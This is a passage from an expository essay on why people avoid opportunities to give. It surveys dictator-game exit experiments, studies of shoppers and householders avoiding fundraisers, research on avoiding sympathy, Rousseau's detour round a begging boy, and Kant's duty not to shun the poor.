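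Dana and colleagues also wanted to rule out three other explanations. Dictators might leave because they think it ends their responsibility for the receiver, because they prefer not to have the option of sharing, or because they think the experimenter wants somebody to use the exit. All three reasons would apply equally in the private version, where almost nobody left. The result counts against the idea that giving is a temptation like the hamburger, since none of the dictators who shared reversed their decision, though they could have done so for a dollar or less.

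It also narrows the possible purposes of crossing the street, at least for these students. They were not afraid of the receiver, who didn't know who they were. They can't have been escaping the request, because they had already answered it when they heard about the exit. An obligation that comes from being near somebody should have been just as strong in the private version, where the receiver sat in the same room and stood to gain as much. The same is true of the kind of guilt a person would feel even if nobody else knew.

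Two of the pedestrian's aims, keeping the money and saving it for better causes, can still help explain why dictators left, but only in combination with some concern about the receiver's reaction. A dictator without that concern would stay and keep $10. Three of the 18 dictators who had kept everything also left. Leaving cost them a dollar, and their only gain was that the receiver didn't learn about the game.

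Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for this concern:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|

X is the sum to divide, m is the gift, μ is the gift that the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much she minds falling short of that expectation. Suppose X = 10 and μ = 5. Giving $5 is worth 5 to her, and giving nothing is worth 10 − 5α. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game doesn't expect a gift. If α is 2, she gives $5 when she has to play and leaves when she can. If α is 0.5, she keeps everything when she has to play, but she still leaves when she can, because staying is worth only 7.5. If α is below 0.2, she stays and keeps the $10.

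The formula explains why both givers and keepers might leave, but it doesn't account for people who are glad to give. It predicts that nobody would turn down the exit to give money when μ is 5, and that nobody would give anything when μ is 0. Yet 26 of the 43 givers in the ordinary games stayed, and more than half of the dictators in the private version gave money to someone who expected none. Dana and colleagues accept that some people really care about others' welfare. Expectations also vary. In interviews afterwards, some participants said that people ought to keep all $10 and that others expected them to.

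### Who leaves, and for how much

Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007), in *Is generosity involuntary?*, estimated the smallest payment each dictator would accept to leave the game. Someone who cares only about how much money each person gets should not accept less than the full sum, because she can always keep all of it by staying. On average, the dictators were willing to leave for 82 per cent of the sum, or $8.20 in a $10 game. Only 36 per cent named a price consistent with either selfishness or a concern for how the money is divided.

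Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, let dictators leave the game at no cost. The 94 dictators, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, first had to divide $10 with one of the people filling in questionnaires outside the room. Next they could play the same game again or pass. Anyone who passed received $10, and the person outside heard nothing about it. At the end the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid only for that one.

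Of the dictators, 74 per cent shared when they had to play and 30 per cent shared when they could pass. The average share given away fell from 27 to 12 per cent. About 41 per cent of the dictators shared when they had to play and passed when they could, 29 per cent shared both times, and 24 per cent shared neither time.

If only money counts, a dictator who shares and then passes contradicts herself more plainly than one who leaves with $9. If she gives $3 in the compulsory game, she chooses ($7, $3) over ($10, $0). When she passes, she takes ($10, $0) although ($7, $3) is still available. This breaks the weak axiom whether or not she prefers more money to less. So two in five of these dictators have incoherent preferences if their choices are described only in terms of money, but they may have ordinary preferences if the description includes what the other person knows.

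In later rounds passing still paid $10, but the sum in the game rose. More dictators played with each increase, but many still passed when the game was worth $12 or $13, giving up $2 or $3 they could have kept for themselves. In the sessions with the highest stakes, all the dictators played only once the game was worth $20.

The first dictators to come back were the ones who had shared least in the compulsory game, so higher stakes did little for the receivers at first. In the sessions where the receiver would learn who the dictator was, receivers got $2.92 per dictator from a compulsory $10 game and $2.07 from an optional $13 game.

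Lazear and colleagues explain this with two pedestrians who would both rather not meet a beggar. If they met him, one would give a little and the other a lot. If crossing the road means a five-minute wait at the light, the one who would give a lot is more likely to wait, because avoiding the beggar saves him more money. For the same reason, a city that paid people to walk past the beggar would first attract those who give the least.

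In her blog post *Generous people cross the street before the beggar*, Katja Grace concludes from this study that the most generous people are the most eager to avoid situations in which they will be generous. This is true only of the reluctant givers. The dictators who liked sharing had no reason to opt out, and those who chose to play the optional $10 game gave slightly more on average than the whole group had given when the game was compulsory. Dana and colleagues found almost no relation between the size of a gift and the decision to leave.

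Grace extends the idea to trade. People hold a company responsible for the welfare of its poor workers, but don't blame other companies for not helping those workers. A conscientious shopper who cannot afford fair-trade goods, or has no time to look into a supplier, may therefore avoid buying from poor people at all, and leave the trade to customers who care less. Grace also recalls a kind girl at high school who did not want a well-paid job because there were so many poor people in the world. Nobody was impressed when Grace suggested that the girl get rich and give the money to the poor.

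Dana and colleagues mention an older case in which the people who helped more also avoided more. In Samuel Gaertner's 1973 study, a caller whose voice suggested that he was African American phoned white liberals and conservatives, pretended to have spent his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Gaertner concluded that liberals worried more about seeming racist if they refused.

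### Changing the menu, and choosing not to know

In the ordinary dictator game, giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) studied nearly 200 dictators and let some of them also take money from the other player. Dictators were less willing to give when they could also take. If they cared only about how the money was divided, the option to take could lead some of them to take, but it should not lead a giver to stop giving without taking anything. Giving nothing seems to look better when the dictator could have taken money, much as the politeness of taking an apple depends on how many are left in the basket.

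Researchers still disagree about how to explain this. In *Poking Holes and Adding Points in Dictator Games*, Cox, Deck and colleagues (2025) ran new versions of the game to challenge existing theories, including those in which people judge a division against a reference point. In some versions, dictators behaved differently from those in earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the studies were run. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) suspect that the effect is partly due to the game's abstractness, and try to weaken it with a less abstract version in which the receiver can leave. Both papers concern the taking option, so they don't replicate the $9 exit, but they are a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages in any one dictator experiment.

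A dictator can also stay in the game and avoid finding out what her choice does. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007. In one version, dictators could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or take $5 and leave the receiver $5. About three quarters took the $5. In another version, the dictator's payments were the same, but chance decided whether the receiver's were swapped, so that taking $6 would leave the receiver $5 and taking $5 would leave the receiver $1. Dictators could find out whether the payments were swapped by clicking a button for free, but 44 per cent didn't.

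Not clicking is a mistake for a person who would give up a dollar so that somebody else could gain four. Half the time the information would change her choice, and the other half she would learn that she could take the $6 with a clear conscience. Not clicking makes more sense for a dictator who wants the $6 but would find it hard to take if she knew that it hurt the receiver, much as a passer-by might keep his eyes on his phone to avoid noticing the beggar.

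In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40 per cent of participants avoid easily available information about how their actions affect others, and that altruistic behaviour falls by 15.6 percentage points as a result. The large sample makes this finding much more reliable than one from an exit experiment with 40 dictators. They also found evidence that people use their ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves.

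If people make excuses to themselves, they must care about more than the receiver's opinion. Catherine Molho and her colleagues tried to separate guilt from shame with dictator games in 20 countries. In some games people could avoid learning how their choices affected a stranger, and in others they chose in public. PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity* reports that guilt explained generosity better than shame did.

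Guilt can depend on what another person hopes for without depending on being identified. That would explain why almost no dictators left the private version of the $9 game, even though they could have felt guilty there too. The dictators who left with $9 were anonymous from the start, so the receiver could have thought badly only of "someone in the room". In Lazear and colleagues' compulsory game, dictators gave $2.92 on average when the receiver would learn who they were and $2.42 when he wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many dictators seem to mind letting down a person who knows there was something to hope for. A pedestrian with that kind of guilt would cross to avoid a beggar who was looking up the street, even if the beggar would never recognise him again, but could walk past if the beggar was asleep.

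## Shoppers and householders who avoid fundraisers

Economists have also studied shoppers and householders who met real fundraisers and did not know they were being studied. The dictators who paid a dollar to leave knew they were in an experiment, and they never had to refuse anyone face to face.

### Bell ringers at a supermarket

In the weeks before Christmas, volunteers for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, stand outside American shops and ring a bell beside a red kettle for donations. For *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman stationed bell ringers at a supermarket near Boston on four weekdays in December 2009. The store had two main doors facing the car park. One ringer always stood at door 1, and half the time a second stood at door 2.

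The ringers also spent half the time avoiding eye contact and speaking only to thank people who gave. The rest of the time they tried to catch each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today." The researchers divided the four days into 16 blocks of about an hour and a half, so that each combination came up once a day and once at each time of day. Observers in parked cars counted each time a shopper went in or out, about 17,600 times in all.

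| | Silent, door 1 | Silent, both doors | Asking, door 1 | Asking, both doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passings at door 1 | 2,563 | 2,508 | 1,728 | 1,918 |
| Passings at door 2 | 2,284 | 2,174 | 2,321 | 2,166 |
| Givers per 23 minutes | 7.4 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Donations per block | $30 | $63 | $51 | $91 |

When there was one bell-ringer, her spoken request raised the number of givers by 55 per cent and the amount given by 69 per cent. It also reduced traffic through her door by nearly a third. When she rang the bell without speaking, there was almost no effect on which main door people used.

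Few of the people who avoided the request went to door 2, where traffic hardly rose. Around the corner from door 1 was a third door, marked "recycling". Andreoni and colleagues learned only afterwards that shoppers could enter the store that way, so they had not counted traffic there. About 800 passings were missing from the other two doors, and they infer that these moved to the third.

They name this as the most important of three flaws in their design. The second is that, with only 16 blocks, the spoken requests might by chance have fallen at quiet times. The third is that every period had at least one ringer. In the summer of 2013 they counted traffic for four days with no fundraisers. In the time slots that matched the four columns of the table, the two main doors had between 4,316 and 4,443 passings. This variation is much smaller than the December drop from 4,847 passings with one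 silent ringer to 4,049 with one who asked, so quiet times are unlikely to explain that drop.

Even with the new counts, the researchers can't tell how many shoppers were already using the third door to get away from the bell, because they measured avoidance against the traffic when there was one silent ringer.

### Would the avoiders have given?

Andreoni and colleagues describe a shopper who stops in the car park to compare her options. Let u₀ be the value to her of entering without meeting the ringer, uₛ the value of passing the ringer and doing whatever she would then do, and c the cost of walking to another door. She walks to the other door if u₀ − c > uₛ.

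Someone might avoid a fundraiser because she would give more than she had planned if asked, or because she would refuse and feel guilty. The pedestrian avoids the beggar for the first reason, but Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of the shoppers who took a detour did so for the second.

They reason that if most of the avoiders would otherwise have given, a lone ringer asking at door 1 should have collected little, because the people most likely to give could easily avoid her. But she had 11.5 givers per session, compared with about 9.9 at the same door when both doors had a ringer who asked. Some givers may have walked over from door 2, but there can't have been many, because adding a second ringer still raised the number of givers by 65 per cent.

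The inference is indirect because givers who walk towards the ringer and those who walk away from her cancel out in the totals, so the researchers can't count either group separately. If avoiders would have given at the same rate as other shoppers, about 14 per cent, then roughly one giver in eight had gone out of her way to give.

Most of these avoiders are therefore like the pedestrian once his guilt at refusing has partly worn off. His actions then do not even seem to conflict, because he keeps his money whether or not the beggar catches him.

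The researchers also compared different shoppers at different times and did not follow anyone from one visit to the next, so although the request increased both giving and avoidance, the same people may not have done both. Much of the giving came from what Andreoni and colleagues call passive givers, who give if they pass a ringer but don't look for one. Such people can have coherent preferences. For example, a shopper who is happier after giving a dollar, by an amount she values at five cents, will give at the door she is already using, but she won't walk to another door if she would pay more than five cents to avoid the walk.

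### A very cold day in Anchorage

Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015), in *Fair weather avoidance*, repeated the Boston experiment in November 2013 at a large store with two doors in Anchorage, Alaska. At some times a young man stood at the right-hand door, said "Please give today" and sold one-dollar pins for a little-known kidney disease charity, and at other times nobody stood there. Three of the researchers had also run the original experiment, so the replication was not fully independent.

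On the three days with normal weather, 51.2 per cent of shoppers came in through the right-hand door when it was free, and 46.2 per cent when the young man was there. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated a drop of 4.5 percentage points, or 8.9 per cent of the door's usual share. This probably explains why the working paper, *Fair Weather Avoidance*, gives the rate of avoidance as 4.5 per cent and the published version as 8.9 per cent. Both figures are far below the rate in Boston. Trachtman and colleagues point out that the Anchorage store had no convenient third door, and that they counted people only on their way in.

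On the fourth day the temperature fell to 0 °F (−18 °C), and the avoidance disappeared. The right-hand door's share was 51.6 per cent without the fundraiser and 50.9 per cent with him. This was a single day, and he was at the door for only one hour, so something other than the cold may have been responsible.

If the cold made shoppers less likely to take a detour, their detours fit the definition of goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that adjusts when circumstances change. Someone who shied away from strangers by reflex would presumably do so in any weather, but someone who walks further to avoid a request should stop when the walk becomes worse than the request, just as roadworks should keep the pedestrian on his own side of the street. Such a shopper ranks a walk in mild weather above being asked, and being asked above a walk in freezing weather.

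If a shopper avoids a fundraiser only when the detour is easy, that is evidence that she has some purpose, but it doesn't show which one. She might dread feeling guilty, want to keep her dollar or be bored by sales talk, and in each case she would use the nearest door at −18 °C.

### Flyers on the doorknob

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) describes an experiment in which fundraisers visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago in 2008. Some collected for a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for a little-known hurricane research centre in another state. One group of households had no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and the fundraisers did not knock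 if a household had ticked it.

If most donors enjoy giving, the flyer should lead to more open doors and more gifts, because they should try to be at home. If people mostly give because they hate to refuse, the flyer should lead to fewer of both, and the box should reduce them further.

Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with a box by about 10. The share who gave without a flyer was 7 per cent for the hospital and 5 per cent for the research centre. The plain flyer made almost no difference to these figures, while the flyer with a box lowered them by about 2 points. Nearly all of that drop was in gifts of $10 or less.

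The evidence on gifts is weaker than the evidence on doors. In the raw figures, the share of people who gave to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9 per cent) than without a flyer (6.8 per cent). The drop appears only after the researchers adjust for factors such as the date, the town and the fundraiser. They had good reason to adjust, because they did not use every kind of flyer in every period, but the adjusted drop for the hospital alone is not statistically significant.

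### The price of saying no

To estimate in dollars how unpleasant people find it to refuse, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much money it takes to get people to open the door. They therefore sent surveyors to another 11,900 households, varying the length of the survey and the payment. When a flyer announced a five-minute survey, about 37 per cent of households opened the door if it offered no payment and about 43 per cent if it offered $10.

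The researchers then fitted a single model to both experiments. They estimate that about a third of households noticed and remembered the flyer. For those households, each dollar's worth of gain or loss they expected at the door changed the chance that they would open it by 4 percentage points. They disliked refusing the hospital as much as losing $3.75, so if they expected to refuse, they were 15 points less likely to open the door. The average drop over all households, including the two thirds who missed the flyer, would be about 5 points. The observed drop was slightly smaller, partly because a few people stayed at home to give.

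Refusing the research centre cost an estimated $1.44, but this figure is much less certain. The estimate for the hospital ranges from about $2.40 to $5, depending on the assumed distribution of generosity.

In the model, a householder with wealth W who gives the hospital g dollars has the utility

U = W − g + a ln(10.6 + g) − s(g).

Here a measures how much she cares about giving to the hospital, and s(g) is the social pressure. This pressure is as unpleasant to her as losing 37.5 cents for every dollar her gift falls short of $10, and it is zero if she gives $10 or more. Someone with an a of zero refuses, because giving a dollar spares her only 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort.

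If a is 12, she would give about $1.40 without any pressure, and would be 9 cents better off than if she gave nothing. With the fundraiser in front of her, she gives about $8.60, which leaves her $2 worse off than if nobody had come. Like the pedestrian, she gives when asked but would pay not to be asked. Her preferences never change, and a single formula describes them.

By these estimates, about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without pressure, but only 52 per cent were glad of the visit. Nearly half of the donors were therefore like the pedestrian, who gives if asked but would rather avoid being asked. This is compatible with the finding that most shoppers who avoided the bell ringer would have refused her, because few of the people a fundraiser approaches give. Even if half of the donors would rather avoid her, most of the people who do so can still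 be people who would have given nothing.

### Pressure or sympathy

DellaVigna and colleagues assume that the householder finds it unpleasant to say no to a fundraiser, but that having one at her door doesn't make her care more about sick children. Andreoni and colleagues treat the request as a cue that arouses sympathy, much as the smell of fresh bread makes people hungry. The shopper then wants to give, and feels guilty if she doesn't. If she knows this about herself, she can manage her sympathy by avoiding the request.

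Shoppers may avoid fundraisers to escape social pressure or to escape their own sympathy. Both explanations predict that asking raises donations, that some people avoid being asked, and that fewer people do so when avoidance is harder. In *Out of Sight or Out of Mind?*, Spurlino (2022) distinguishes the explanations by imagining a shopper with an invisibility cloak. She can walk straight past the fundraiser if she was avoiding social pressure, but the cloak doesn't help if she was avoiding her own sympathy, because she can still hear the appeal.

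Andreoni and colleagues think the silent ringers are evidence against explanations based on a person's image. A shopper could look or feel generous by giving to a silent ringer just as well as to one who asked, and she could hardly have overlooked a woman in a bright red apron ringing a bell. But walking past someone who neither speaks nor looks at you is not much like refusing her. Andreoni and colleagues accept that the social pressure model can also explain their results, as long as a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell.

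In their review *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Molho list inattention, along with guilt and shame, as a cause of such behaviour. Inattention may explain why some shoppers gave nothing to the silent ringers, but it can't explain the detours, because people have to notice a fundraiser to avoid one.

DellaVigna and colleagues also find evidence of pressure in how few households gave by post or online. Only one of the 7,668 did, although a person who cared about the hospital but disliked visitors could have sent a cheque. This is a good reason to doubt that people were merely avoiding a tedious conversation. It is weaker evidence against sympathy, because a feeling that arises on the doorstep gives nobody a reason to post a cheque the day before. The economist Lise Vesterlund makes a similar point, which Spurlino repeats. If the visitors had been selling ice cream, many households might also have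 ticked the box, but to avoid temptation rather than because they found it hard to refuse.

People may also avoid a request that no person makes. In *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?* (2013), Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant studied a large Swedish chain of stores as it introduced new recycling machines that let customers donate their bottle and can deposits to charity. Recycling fell substantially in the month the machines arrived and fell further in the following months. An explanation that depends on a fundraiser's presence doesn't easily account for this decline, because customers had no fundraiser to disappoint, though other customers may have been watching.

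Spurlino tried to separate the two explanations with an online experiment at New York University in early 2021. Half of the 124 students wrote appeals for a Covid relief charity, and the other half each had $10 to keep or donate. Donors could choose in one round whether the writer would learn how much they gave, and in the next whether to read the writer's appeal. A random draw gave them what they had chosen 60 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, so Spurlino could also see what people did when they tried to avoid the appeal or the writer's knowing their donation, but failed.

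Being seen raised donations by about $1.30 and reading the appeal raised them by about $1, but there were too few donors to establish either effect firmly. Forty-eight per cent of the donors chose not to be seen, but only 21 per cent chose not to read the appeal, which favours social pressure as the explanation for avoidance. Spurlino suggests that people may choose to read the appeal because they do not realise how it will affect them, enjoy being moved to give, or are curious about what it says.

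*Avoidance of Altruistic Triggers* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar online test with 1,400 people, which got the opposite result. Sympathy and social pressure both raised donations and led to avoidance, but people avoided sympathy more. Participants also seemed to predict correctly how each would affect their giving. *Giving as a Self-Control Problem* (2025), by the same researchers, notes that emotions such as compassion are fleeting and can be manipulated, so people may want to commit themselves in advance.

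The larger sample is a reason to give the second result more weight, but the 2024 paper was a work in progress. Both results could be correct for the appeals tested, since an appeal by a fellow student may be easier to face than one designed to arouse sympathy.

More recent fieldwork supports part of the sympathy explanation. *Giving from Cues* (2026) reports an experiment with 105,000 donors in which an appeal that mentioned fellow donors to increase giving instead reduced it by 33 per cent, probably because it made people think of needs close to home rather than around the world. What people want to give can therefore depend on what a request brings to mind, even if it tells them nothing new. But the experiment did not test whether people foresee such effects and avoid them.

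### Does being asked make people better off?

If people go out of their way to avoid a request, it presumably makes them worse off. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that an unannounced visit for the hospital left the average household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10, including households where nobody opened the door. The visit raised an average of 72 cents, or 24 cents after the fundraiser's wages, so the hospital would have to do more than four dollars' worth of good with each dollar it kept for the visits to be worthwhile overall. Visits for the unpopular research centre did less harm, at 44 cents per household, because people found it easier to refuse.

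In a 2012 summary for Oxford University Press, the researchers expect similar results from other high-pressure methods, such as phone campaigns and charity auctions, but less so from letters.

The estimate for the bell ringers is much more favourable. Going from the first door to the third added about 70 feet of walking, or 16 seconds, which Andreoni and colleagues value at 8 cents based on local wages. For a shopper who was only just willing to make that walk, the discomfort of refusing must have been equivalent to losing about 8 cents. They assume an average of 4 cents for shoppers who walked past the ringer. On these figures, the campaign was worthwhile even if donors gained almost nothing from giving, as long as each dollar donated was worth at least 62.5 cents to whoever received it.

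The cost of refusing is nearly fifty times as high on the doorstep as at the supermarket. Some of this difference may be real, since the typical gift was about $10 on the doorstep and $1.20 at the store. The methods also account for part of it. Andreoni and colleagues say they could not put a dollar value on avoidance as precisely, and that the effect of fundraising on welfare remains an open question.

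Both calculations also rely on what people want before anyone asks them. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that if someone likes giving when face to face with a fundraiser, but not when reading a flyer, they have measured only that person's interests at the time of reading the flyer. Spurlino thinks the losses would look much smaller if sympathy were the explanation.

That depends on whether she approves of her sympathy. The working paper of the bell-ringer study contrasts people's awareness of their sympathy with the "pernicious social costs of fundraising". Yet in the published version, Andreoni and colleagues describe a shopper who expects to be moved to give too much. The request makes her worse off by her own standards in the car park, just as the hamburger does in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Noor and Ren would expect her to think that she ought to give, in which case the request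 helps her do what she believes is right. In an earlier laboratory study by Andreoni and Rao, people who gave after exchanging messages with the recipient were mostly glad they had given.

Whether people feel pressure or sympathy matters much less if they would refuse anyway, since being asked makes them feel bad and the charity gets nothing. In Spurlino's experiment, those who tried to avoid being seen gave about $3 whether or not they succeeded. Letting such people decline in advance spares them at little cost to the charity. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the opt-out box cut the average household's loss from a visit by the hospital's fundraiser from $1.10 to 56 cents. It also raised the hospital's takings after wages from 24 to 29 cents by their estimate, partly because fundraisers could skip the houses that had ticked it. *It's me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable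 Giving* reports a laboratory experiment in which letting people avoid repeated requests did not reduce donations, and suggests that some may give more out of gratitude.

Some people want to be asked to give. In a December 2025 survey of Americans' attitudes to charities (*Openness to Solicitation*, 2026), 28 per cent of respondents said they might give more if a charity approached them, and another 14 per cent said they would like charities to approach them more often. Answering a survey is easier than meeting a fundraiser at the door, so some of these people may well tick the box when the flyer comes.

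## Rousseau's detour and the reasons a person does not know

Shoppers who walk to another door to avoid a bell ringer presumably know why they are doing it. In *The Reveries of the Solitary Walker*, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes avoiding a beggar for some time without noticing that he was doing so. He wrote the book in Paris in the last two years of his life, and it came out in 1782, four years after his death.

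### The lame boy at the Barrière d'Enfer

Rousseau had set out along a new boulevard to look for plants beside the river Bièvre. As he approached the Barrière d'Enfer, one of the gates of Paris, he turned right and went round by the Fontainebleau road. The route hardly mattered to him, but he remembered that he had turned off there several times before, always without thinking. He looked for the cause and laughed when he found it.

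In summer a woman sold fruit, herbal tea and small loaves on a corner by the gate, while her son, who walked on crutches, begged from passers-by. At first the boy charmed Rousseau, who gladly gave him money and enjoyed getting him to chatter. The pleasure became a habit, which somehow turned into a kind of duty and began to weigh on him. He particularly disliked the little speech he had to hear each time, in which the boy kept calling him "Monsieur Rousseau" to show that he knew him. Rousseau grew less willing to pass the corner and eventually got used to going round it.

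Rousseau was troubled that he had come to owe the money, but he never complains about the money itself. The pedestrian might believe he owes a beggar a coin because he has walked close to him, but Rousseau believed his own earlier gifts had created the debt. He explains that a stranger has no right to complain if you turn down his first request, but if you turn down a request you granted before, you disappoint a hope you yourself encouraged.

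We can use invented numbers here, as we did for the pedestrian. Suppose the detour is worth −1 to Rousseau, the coin and the speech together −2, refusing −5, and the pleasure of giving p. If he keeps to the boulevard he will give, which is worth p − 2 to him, so he should turn off once p drops below 1. In June p is 4, so he walks straight on and gains 2. By August p is 0, so he turns off and loses 1 instead of 2. His preferences changed between June and August, but an observer who lumped the two months together might think he had contradicted himself.

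Rousseau recognised the same pattern in the rest of his life. People he had helped once took the first favour as a promise of more, and he found that feeling obliged could spoil even a good deed he would have done unasked. He learned to anticipate this, and often held back from a good deed he wanted to do and could have done because he dreaded what he would owe afterwards. This avoidance is more thorough than the detour, since it prevents even the first gift.

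It is unclear whether Rousseau ever wanted the boy's welfare for its own sake. He writes that when he gives, he is giving himself a pleasure. The psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that even heroic acts may be ways to gain a reward or escape guilt. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains how to test such suspicions by changing the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves the suspected goal and seeing whether it continues. For example, if someone still shows an interest after the grades are in, she was not doing so to get a better grade.

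Rousseau's summer was a rough version of this test. The pleasure ended, the boy needed money as much as before, and the gifts mostly stopped. If Rousseau had wanted above all to see the boy fed, he could have sent the coins with somebody else, but he doesn't mention doing so. He may still have cared about the boy, because a heavy burden can outweigh a real concern. His own prediction is more flattering, though it comes from his daydreams. He writes that if nobody knew his face, he would do good to everyone freely, and that if he had the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, his one lasting wish would be to see all hearts content.

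### Did he find the cause or make it up?

Rousseau opens this chapter, which he calls the Sixth Walk, by claiming that almost every mechanical movement, meaning one we make without thinking, has a cause we could find in our hearts if we knew how to look. The claim is very hard to refute, because anyone who looks and finds nothing may not know how to look. Rousseau also concludes from the detour that the motives of most of his actions are less clear to him than he used to think. If so, he has reason to be careful about the motive he has just found.

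The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for such caution in 1977, arguing that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and, when asked for a reason, offer whatever seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that the position could have affected their choice.

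Rousseau may have made a similar mistake. Perhaps he first turned off because the Fontainebleau road was shadier, and thought of the boy only when he wanted an explanation. That explanation certainly suited him, because by the end of the walk he concludes that he was never made for society, where everything is constraint, obligation and duty. A man who sees himself this way will easily interpret a change of route as a flight from duty. He also believed that his enemies controlled his life and set traps for him in the form of good deeds, and when the boy used his name, he suspected that somebody had coached the boy. He may have been avoiding these enemies, real or imagined, more than any debt to the boy.

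Rousseau remembers growing reluctant to pass the corner before he began to avoid it. This supports his explanation, because the shade would not explain his reluctance. Even if he invented the explanation, it could still be true. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can often explain their own behaviour no better than an observer could, but observers are sometimes right. A friend who had walked with Rousseau all summer and seen his smile fade might well have come to the same conclusion.

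The detour could also have been a conditioned habit. The first time Rousseau happened to go another way, he escaped the speech, and the relief made him a little more likely to go that way again. After enough repetitions he would turn right with no aim in mind.

The boy's mother kept her stall only in summer, so Rousseau's route in winter would help show whether he was avoiding the boy or acting from habit. If he was avoiding the boy, he should have gone straight on in December, whereas pure habit would have kept him turning right for a while. He doesn't say what he did then, but in the original French of the *Sixième promenade* he writes that he made the detour "le plus souvent" (most of the time), a detail that the 1796 English translation leaves out. If the exceptions were days when he could see that the boy wasn't there, he was adjusting his route to the circumstances, as goal-directed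 behaviour requires, whether or not he thought about it.

Habit and purpose overlap here, because relief can only train a man to avoid something that he minds. A person can also have a goal without knowing about it, on both the behavioural and the functionalist view. Rousseau may also have been dimly aware of his reason all along, since he says only that it had never come "distinctly" to his mind.

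### Choosing the less moving appeal

Psychologists have studied other people who avoid feeling sympathy. In a 2014 review of research on empathy, Zaki describes someone who notices a homeless person in a wheelchair 100 feet away. He feels little at that distance, but he can foresee feeling sad or guilty close up, so he crosses the street. Zaki holds that people can pursue the goal of avoiding such feelings without being aware of it. Much of his evidence comes from priming experiments, in which a subtle reminder of a goal, such as cooperation, leads people to act on it without realising. This evidence is shaky because other researchers have repeated several famous priming experiments and failed to find the same effects.

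A simpler study in Zaki's review is closer to Rousseau's detour. In 1988 the psychologist Mark Pancer put a table with a charity appeal in a busy university walkway and measured how far from it people walked. They kept further away when the appeal showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. Nobody was sitting at the table, so they had nobody to refuse. Probably few of them consciously decided to walk a wider curve, though Pancer's measurements can't show what they were thinking.

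Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, tested whether people avoid sympathy because of what it might lead them to do. Participants chose which of two versions of a homeless man's appeal to hear, one likely to arouse empathy and one not. Some did not know that they would be able to help him. Others knew, and expected helping to be a small burden. The rest knew, and expected it to be a large one, and they chose the moving version less often than either of the other groups.

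People who expected no request, or only a small one, avoided the moving version less often than those who expected a demanding one, so a general dislike of sad stories or of requests does not explain the difference. For those who expected a request, it was coming whichever version they heard, so choosing the less moving one only spared them a feeling that would have made it harder to say no. This supports the view that shoppers avoid fundraisers partly to escape their own sympathy, although a person might also choose the less moving appeal to feel less guilty about refusing.

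Cameron and colleagues, in *Empathy is hard work*, argue that people also avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. In their experiments, Social Work Today reports, participants chose between two decks of pictures and on average picked the one that required them to empathise 35 per cent of the time. Nobody asked them for a donation, and they avoided empathising even with people who were smiling. Effort might explain why some of Shaw and colleagues' participants preferred the less moving appeal, but it doesn't explain why more of them did so when helping demanded more of them.

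A person who can't get away from a sufferer may think less of him instead. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes an experiment in which 173 people read about a homeless man and expected to watch his appeal for help. One of the researchers suggests that people who find helping emotionally risky may deny that the other person has much of a mental life, even if they wish him no harm. Rousseau's suspicion that somebody had coached the boy could have protected Rousseau in a similar way, since it is easier to walk away from a child who seems to be reciting lines.

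Shaw and colleagues' participants made a more deliberate choice than Rousseau did at the gate. They knew that a request was coming and could choose between two appeals, so the experiment is good evidence that people act to avoid feeling sympathy, but it does not show that they can do so unknowingly. By the time Rousseau was avoiding the boy, he had little sympathy left to avoid. The participants were more like him when he held back from a first good deed because he foresaw where it would lead.

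### Kant on going round the poor

Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to shield oneself from sympathy in this way. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he writes that we have a duty to seek out the places where the poor are found instead of going round them, and not to flee sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape painful feelings (quoted in full in Wehofsits, *Mitgefühl in Kants Ethik*). His reason is that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty might not accomplish by itself.

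Kant thinks we should cultivate sympathy as a means of fulfilling our duty to help people, not because feeling it is a duty in its own right. Philosophers disagree about how it helps. *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs* (Paytas 2015) discusses two common answers: sympathy moves us when duty fails to, or it alerts us to suffering and shows us what kind of help people need. Marcia Baron objects to the first that anyone who looks for feelings to back up his duty has already stopped treating duty as a sufficient reason. Paytas argues that people in distress need sympathy from others, which money cannot replace. Wehofsits thinks that cultivated sympathy also removes obstacles such as indifference, and that it takes more than catching other people's misery like a disease.

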